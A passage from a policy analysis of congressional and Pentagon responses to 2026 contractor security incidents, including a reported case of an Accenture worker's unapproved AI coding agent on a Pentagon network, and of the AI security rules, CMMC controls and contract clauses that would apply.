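On 19 May, the day after Krebs's report, Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, sent a letter requesting an urgent classified briefing. Axios' *Senator requests classified briefing on CISA credentials leak* (2026) called it the first congressional response. Hassan (2026) set a deadline of 5 June and listed 12 questions, including how long the credentials had been public, whether anyone had used them, why CISA's controls had failed, which contractor was responsible, and whether it had violated the security requirements in its contract.

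In a letter the same day, Representatives Bennie Thompson and Delia Ramirez demanded a briefing that would cover "corrective actions related to the contractor personnel involved" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They suspected that CISA could not manage its contractors properly after losing nearly 1,000 staff under the Trump administration. The leak gave Democrats evidence for a complaint they were already making, which may partly explain why the response was so fast.

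Republican interest came later, when Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote on 11 June and asked for answers by 25 June. Grassley (2026) first asked whether the reporting was accurate, then requested a timeline and all records of CISA's response. He also requested copies of CISA's policies on contractors' use of public cloud platforms such as GitHub. That request would apply equally well to a contractor's use of a personal AI account.

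In its July account, CISA publicly answered several of these questions, including how it learned of the leak, what it did next, what it found in its logs and how it had tightened its controls. It did not say how long the files had been public or whether Nightwing had broken its contract, and it did not include the policies Grassley had requested. It is not publicly known whether Hassan received her briefing, which would have been classified, or whether CISA answered Grassley's letter separately.

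In October, GAO, Congress's auditor, was also preparing to examine a summer hack of a Department of Homeland Security information network, along with other incidents. A person familiar with the review expected GAO to criticize the department for telling Congress late, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents*. CISA is part of the department, but it is unclear whether the GitHub leak is among those incidents.

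### The July theft claim against Accenture

Accenture also had its own breach in 2026. In July a seller using the name "888" on a cybercrime forum advertised what they said was just over 35 gigabytes of stolen Accenture source code. The seller claimed the data also included encryption keys, configuration files and access tokens for Microsoft's Azure cloud service. As evidence they posted a screenshot that appeared to show someone copying a code repository from an Accenture address.

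Accenture confirmed only an isolated security incident, and said that it had dealt with the source and that its operations and services were unaffected. According to eSecurity Planet, the company did not verify how much data the intruder had taken or what kind. It also did not disclose how the intruder got in, whether the keys still worked or whether the incident affected customers' data. The same seller had tried to sell Accenture employee data after a breach at another company in 2024, but that does not show that the July claims were true.

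No source connects the July theft with the Pentagon system in WIRED's report, but Accenture responded to the two differently. In July it confirmed an incident and played down its effects, while it told WIRED that the allegations were "without merit". Accenture may have taken this much firmer position because the allegations were wrong. It was also an easier position to take when no seller was displaying a screenshot and no government agency was confirming the story.

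### How the responses compare

| | FBI breach | CISA leak | Reported Pentagon incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agency confirm it? | Yes | Yes, when the first report appeared | No, it declined to comment |
| Could outsiders verify it? | Partly: reporters had a sample of the data, but no proof of the missed patch | Yes: the files were public and some keys worked | No |
| Known penalty for the individual | Removed from FBI work | Access revoked | None |
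| Known penalty for the company | None | None | None |
| First known letter from Congress | None found | One day after the first report | None found |

The CISA leak drew the fastest response of the three and was the easiest to verify. Lawmakers who wrote to CISA could cite file names and outside experts, but nothing comparable is public about the Pentagon system. This suggests that the muted reaction to WIRED's report is partly due to the lack of public evidence.

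The FBI breach fits this explanation badly. The bureau confirmed it, journalists had seen some of the data, and the victims included people in sensitive intelligence jobs, but searches found no letter from Congress about it. Lawmakers may have preferred private briefings, or may have written letters that the searches missed. The CISA leak came in May, while the FBI breach became public six weeks before the midterm elections, when members had less time for oversight.

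Grassley's letter to CISA is another reason for caution. In it, he mentions that he wrote to the agency in February about allegations that its previous acting director might have exposed sensitive information on a public version of ChatGPT. So an unconfirmed allegation about an AI tool was enough to prompt at least one letter, although that case involved the head of an agency and WIRED's report concerns an unnamed worker at a contractor.

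WIRED's report also competed with other breaches for attention. On 5 October, *Pentagon personnel breach — undetected for months — renews cyber standard scrutiny* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described intruders who had read sensitive personnel records for about nine months before anyone noticed. *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in November President Trump acknowledged a separate hack of an FBI crime database that police across the country use. Both breaches involved actual intruders, while WIRED's sources described a danger that someone might have exploited, with no known thief or victims.

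Three cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. The cases differ in agency, time of year, kind of data and political interests, and any of these could explain why Congress responded differently. A letter next month about WIRED's report would also change the comparison.

The pattern in the penalties is more consistent, but it may partly reflect how recent the cases are. An agency can revoke one person's access in minutes. Ending a contract takes longer and may leave the agency without the people who run its systems. Fraud cases take longer still. Prosecutors indicted the former Accenture manager Danielle Hillmer in December 2025 over conduct that allegedly ended in November 2021. Any penalty against Accenture or Nightwing over the events of 2026 could take years to become public.

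The Pentagon's silence has not been unusually long by comparison. CISA gave its detailed account 52 days after Krebs's first report, and 52 days after WIRED's article would be 20 December. But CISA had admitted from the start that there was something to investigate.

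## Security requirements for contractors that use AI

In December 2025, ten months before WIRED's article, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write new security rules for AI. Some of these rules are supposed to bind contractors, but none of those appear to be public yet. Congress meant them for AI systems that the department buys, not for an employee's personal account. The Pentagon's existing program for checking contractors' security also would not have covered the reported incident, because it applies to companies' own computers and not to work on a Pentagon network.

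### The 2026 defense authorization act

Congress sets military policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, and two of its sections deal with AI security.

Section 1512 of the FY2026 NDAA gave the defense secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put a department-wide AI security policy in place. The policy must address data leakage and planted commands ("adversarial prompt injection" in the act) and set standards for monitoring and auditing AI systems. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text.

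The same section required a report to the House and Senate armed services committees by 31 August, on topics including the risks of "authorized and unauthorized artificial intelligence software". Congress had therefore asked about unapproved AI tools before 2026, the year in which WIRED's sources placed the incident. The request concerns software used "by the Department", so officials could have left contractors' staff out of the report. That would have been a large omission, because contractors work on the same networks. If officials already knew about the Accenture worker's agent, the committees may have learned of it from this report two months before the public did.

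Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI and then amend the DFARS so that contractors have to follow it. Ferraro calls the measure "an important first" in *CMMC for AI*, an article for the law firm Crowell & Moring.

The Section 1513 framework would probably not have covered the worker's account. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the section applies to AI systems "acquired by the Department of Defense" and to the companies that develop, deploy, store or host them. Accenture would have to follow the framework for a chatbot that the Pentagon hired it to install, but the Pentagon did not acquire the worker's personal subscription.

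The framework could still improve the security of approved agents. It must cover insider threats, continuous monitoring and incident reporting, so it could include rules on the accounts an agent may use. However, the section requires the Pentagon to prioritize the most capable AI systems and to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The resulting framework might focus on preventing spies from stealing a model and barely address what the model can do with an administrator's password.

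Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the DFARS changes. It required only a progress update to Congress, also by 16 June, so the Pentagon could take years to write a contract clause without breaking the law. A separate framework for assessing AI models, which must include security requirements, is due in June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

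Neither the Section 1512 policy nor the Section 1513 framework appears to be public. The Pentagon may have sent its report and update to Congress privately, as it often does. Its September instruction on software covers some of the same topics, such as training, but deals mainly with how the department develops and manages software.

### How CMMC works

The Pentagon uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that contractors protect government information on their own computers. Contractors already had to follow most of the security requirements, but CMMC makes proof of compliance a condition of winning a contract. According to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*, the contract clause that requires CMMC, DFARS 252.204-7021, generally applies unless the Pentagon is buying only off-the-shelf commercial products.

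| Level | What it protects | Requirements | Original plan | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | 110 | Outside assessor every three years for most contracts | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | CUI in the most sensitive programs | The same 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors | Suspended |

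The 110 requirements come from NIST SP 800-171, a standard for protecting CUI outside government systems. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails to meet, so a score can fall far below zero, as MORSECORP's true score did. A company with at least 88 points can get a conditional Level 2 status if its gaps are minor enough, but it must close them within 180 days.

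A senior official at the company must also affirm every year that the company still complies. If the official knows the affirmation is false, the company could face a case under the False Claims Act.

### Davies suspends the outside checks

The Pentagon began phasing in CMMC on 10 November 2025, starting with self-assessments. The second phase, set for 10 November 2026, would have required many companies that handle CUI to pass an outside assessment before they could win a contract, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026).

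Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, suspended that phase on 13 July 2026. A companion memo from Michael Duffey, the acquisition chief, told officials to remove outside and government assessments from new solicitations and existing contracts, according to Byte Back (2026), a law blog. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) called the decision a surprise reversal after rulemaking that went back to 2019.

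Davies's stated reason was the burden on small companies. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* quotes her as saying the program was creating "prohibitive compliance costs". She set up a task force to review the whole program in 60 days. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that by September the department had received more than 1,100 responses from industry, totaling over 10,000 pages, and that more than half supported the pause. This support is unsurprising, because many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments.

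Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by 27 October, two days before WIRED's article. The Department of War describes the program as paused in its first phase. The suspension left the security requirements in force but removed most of the independent checks on whether companies meet them. The department can still carry out some assessments itself.

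The suspension also complicates Section 1513, in which Congress told the Pentagon to build its AI framework, as far as feasible, as an extension of existing programs, including CMMC. The Pentagon now has to extend CMMC while rewriting it. That could delay the AI rules, or it could let the task force write both sets of rules together.

Davies also said in September that CMMC should be more dynamic and rely less on assessments at a single point in time. If a company is assessed on one day every three years, a hidden coding agent that runs for two months has about a one in 18 chance of running on that day. Even then, an assessor who looked mainly at written policies and a sample of computers could easily miss it.

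### Which controls a personal coding agent would violate

NIST published the version of SP 800-171 that CMMC currently uses in 2020, before coding agents were in common use. Several of its requirements still apply to them, for example if an employee connects a personal coding agent to a contractor's own system that holds CUI and gives the agent an administrator's login.

The standard requires the company to verify and limit connections to outside systems. The agent's model runs on servers that the company has not approved for this purpose, so the connection would violate the rule as soon as the agent sent the model text from a protected file. The DFARS clause that contains the 72-hour rule also requires an outside cloud service handling such information to meet a federal security baseline, which an employee's consumer subscription would not meet.

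To meet the authentication requirements, the company must identify and verify its users and any "processes acting on behalf of users", which clearly include a coding agent. If the agent logs in with the employee's password, the system verifies only the employee. The company must also be able to trace each action to an individual user, and letting an agent use the employee's login would undermine that. Programmers often run scripts under their own accounts, which the company could reasonably defend for a short script the programmer has read, but less reasonably for an agent that chooses its own commands.

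Least privilege is harder to apply. Writing code rarely requires administrative rights, so giving them to an agent for that purpose would be a violation. Starting cloud servers may require some of those rights. The company could comply by creating a separate account for the agent that can only start servers of one type. The employee's full login would almost certainly give the agent too much access.

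The monitoring requirements apply more to the company than to the employee. The company must monitor traffic entering and leaving its systems and identify unauthorized use. If an agent ran unnoticed for two months, that would suggest poor monitoring but not prove a violation, because encrypted traffic to a popular AI service can look like ordinary browsing. A password sent to an unfamiliar website should be easier to notice if the company inspects what leaves its network.

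Even the 15 basic requirements of Level 1 cover outside connections, authentication and the monitoring of traffic at a network's edge. A company that tolerated a personal agent could therefore break several of them, even if it handled no CUI. The requirement for least privilege appears only at Level 2.

### Work inside a Pentagon network

CMMC would probably not have applied to most of what WIRED described. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) describes the program as a way of "assessing contractor implementation" of security requirements in the Pentagon's supply chain. The program's regulation covers contractors' own systems and expressly excludes federal systems that contractors operate for the government. Accenture could therefore have had a perfect CMMC score of 110 while one of its workers ran an agent on NIPRNet.

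The 72-hour rule may have required Accenture to report an incident on a system it ran for the government, even though the exclusion meant that no CMMC assessor would have examined that system.

The worker's computer may be an exception. If it belonged to Accenture and stored or processed CUI, it would fall under CMMC. Companies can leave a computer out of an assessment if it only displays a remote desktop and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. But the reason for leaving it out would no longer hold if an agent on the computer captured the displayed text and sent it to an outside model.

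Pentagon systems follow a larger NIST catalog, SP 800-53, which includes its own versions of all four controls and is the source of most of the contractor standard. A contractor has to show that its own system complies, whereas Pentagon officials authorize NIPRNet and are responsible for monitoring it. The government would therefore be at least partly responsible for a failure to notice the agent there.

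### The October memo on buying AI

On 20 October 2026, nine days before WIRED's article, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, issued a memo on AI purchases. The memo carries out an order from President Trump that language models bought by the government must be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It has nothing to do with passwords or networks, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

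The memo contains three templates. Officials use one to choose what a vendor must disclose, another to ask for it in a solicitation, and the last to write the obligation into the contract. They can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, but compliance with the White House's principles is mandatory. Harper's account mentions no requirement about an agent's access, such as which accounts it may use or which websites it may contact.

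The Pentagon could follow the memo's example and send contracting staff a template that forbids contractors to connect an AI agent to a Pentagon system without written approval, rather than wait for a formal amendment to the DFARS. The template would bind a company only once an official had put it into that company's contract, so at first it would cover only some contractors. It would still be much faster than CMMC, which took about six years to go from early planning to its first phase.

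### The 2027 defense bill

Both chambers' versions of the fiscal 2027 NDAA predate WIRED's report. The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by 15 October the full House had passed a version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own.

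The most relevant proposal, Section 1501 of an early draft from the House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cyber and technology, would create a "Department of Defense AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program". The program could help the Pentagon learn from failures of AI agents, but it would apply to a case like the Accenture worker's only if it covered contractors and unapproved tools as well as the department's own AI. The draft's Section 1512, on deploying AI models rapidly, is unrelated to Section 1512 of the 2026 act.

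The Senate Armed Services Committee proposes a new under secretary of defense for cyber, information and networks. The position could change who writes and enforces the Pentagon's rules on AI tools, but creating it would not by itself impose any duty on contractors. The separate Senate bill on oversight of large AI contractors also came before the article.

The final text of the FY27 NDAA was not settled in early December, so negotiators could still add a provision in response to WIRED's report. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that lawmakers were considering stricter export controls on AI chips for the bill. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* links to the House versions of the bill but not to a compromise with the Senate. No sponsor is known to have cited WIRED's report in support of a provision.

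### What the new Congress could do

Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. In its post-election analysis, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

Outsiders could learn a lot more about this incident through subpoenas. The Democrats who wrote to CISA in May about its leaked passwords were in the minority and could only ask for answers. From January, committees led by Democrats will be able to demand documents, including Accenture's investigation and any incident report it filed. They may focus on other AI issues instead, since children's chatbots, lost jobs and data centers' electricity use all affect more voters than a disputed incident on a military network.

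New legislation would take longer. If Congress finishes the 2027 act in December, the next annual defense bill probably won't become law until late 2027. President Trump would have to sign that bill, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto. The Pentagon would then have to turn any new requirement into a contract clause.

### Do contractors need a new clause on agents?

The simplest argument against a new clause is that the conduct WIRED described was almost certainly forbidden already, and a worker who ignored the existing rules might well have ignored another. The worker reportedly gave an outside program an administrator's login, which would conflict with rules on passwords, outside connections and least privilege. Harper reported that the September instruction now also bans putting non-public code into unapproved AI services.

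On this view, the real failure was in enforcement. Apparently nobody noticed the agent for two months. Blocking unapproved AI services on NIPRNet, or replacing long-lived passwords with credentials that expire within hours, would probably have helped more than a new paragraph in Accenture's contract. Complying with new clauses also costs money, and the Pentagon has just suspended part of CMMC because small companies said they could not afford it.

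A contract clause would be aimed mainly at the employer, who has more power than one worker to prevent the problem. Neither the September instruction nor CMMC normally binds a company for work inside the Pentagon's network, so the matter is left to individual contracts. A standard clause could require every contractor to know which agents its staff connect to government systems and to report any unapproved agent it finds, whoever owns the system. That reporting requirement would remove much of the uncertainty over whether Accenture had to report.

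The case for new rules is stronger for approved agents, because existing rules are fairly clear about personal accounts but provide little guidance on official agents on approved servers. The phrase "processes acting on behalf of users" implies that someone must identify the agent, but it doesn't specify how much the agent may do once it has logged in. Contractors have to work this out for each system, and a cautious company may lose work to one that takes more risks.

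A short clause could deal with most of this by requiring that each agent have its own account and a named person responsible for it, and that the network owner approve its rights and the websites it can reach. These conditions are similar to the limits the Army already places on its own agents. They would cost much less than an outside assessment of 110 requirements, though large contractors with thousands of agents would need software to keep track of them.

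Neither position depends on whether WIRED's account is accurate. The rules for approved agents have a gap even if Accenture is right that the allegations have no merit. If WIRED's sources are right, a clause would have made Accenture's duties clearer, but someone would still have had to notice the agent.
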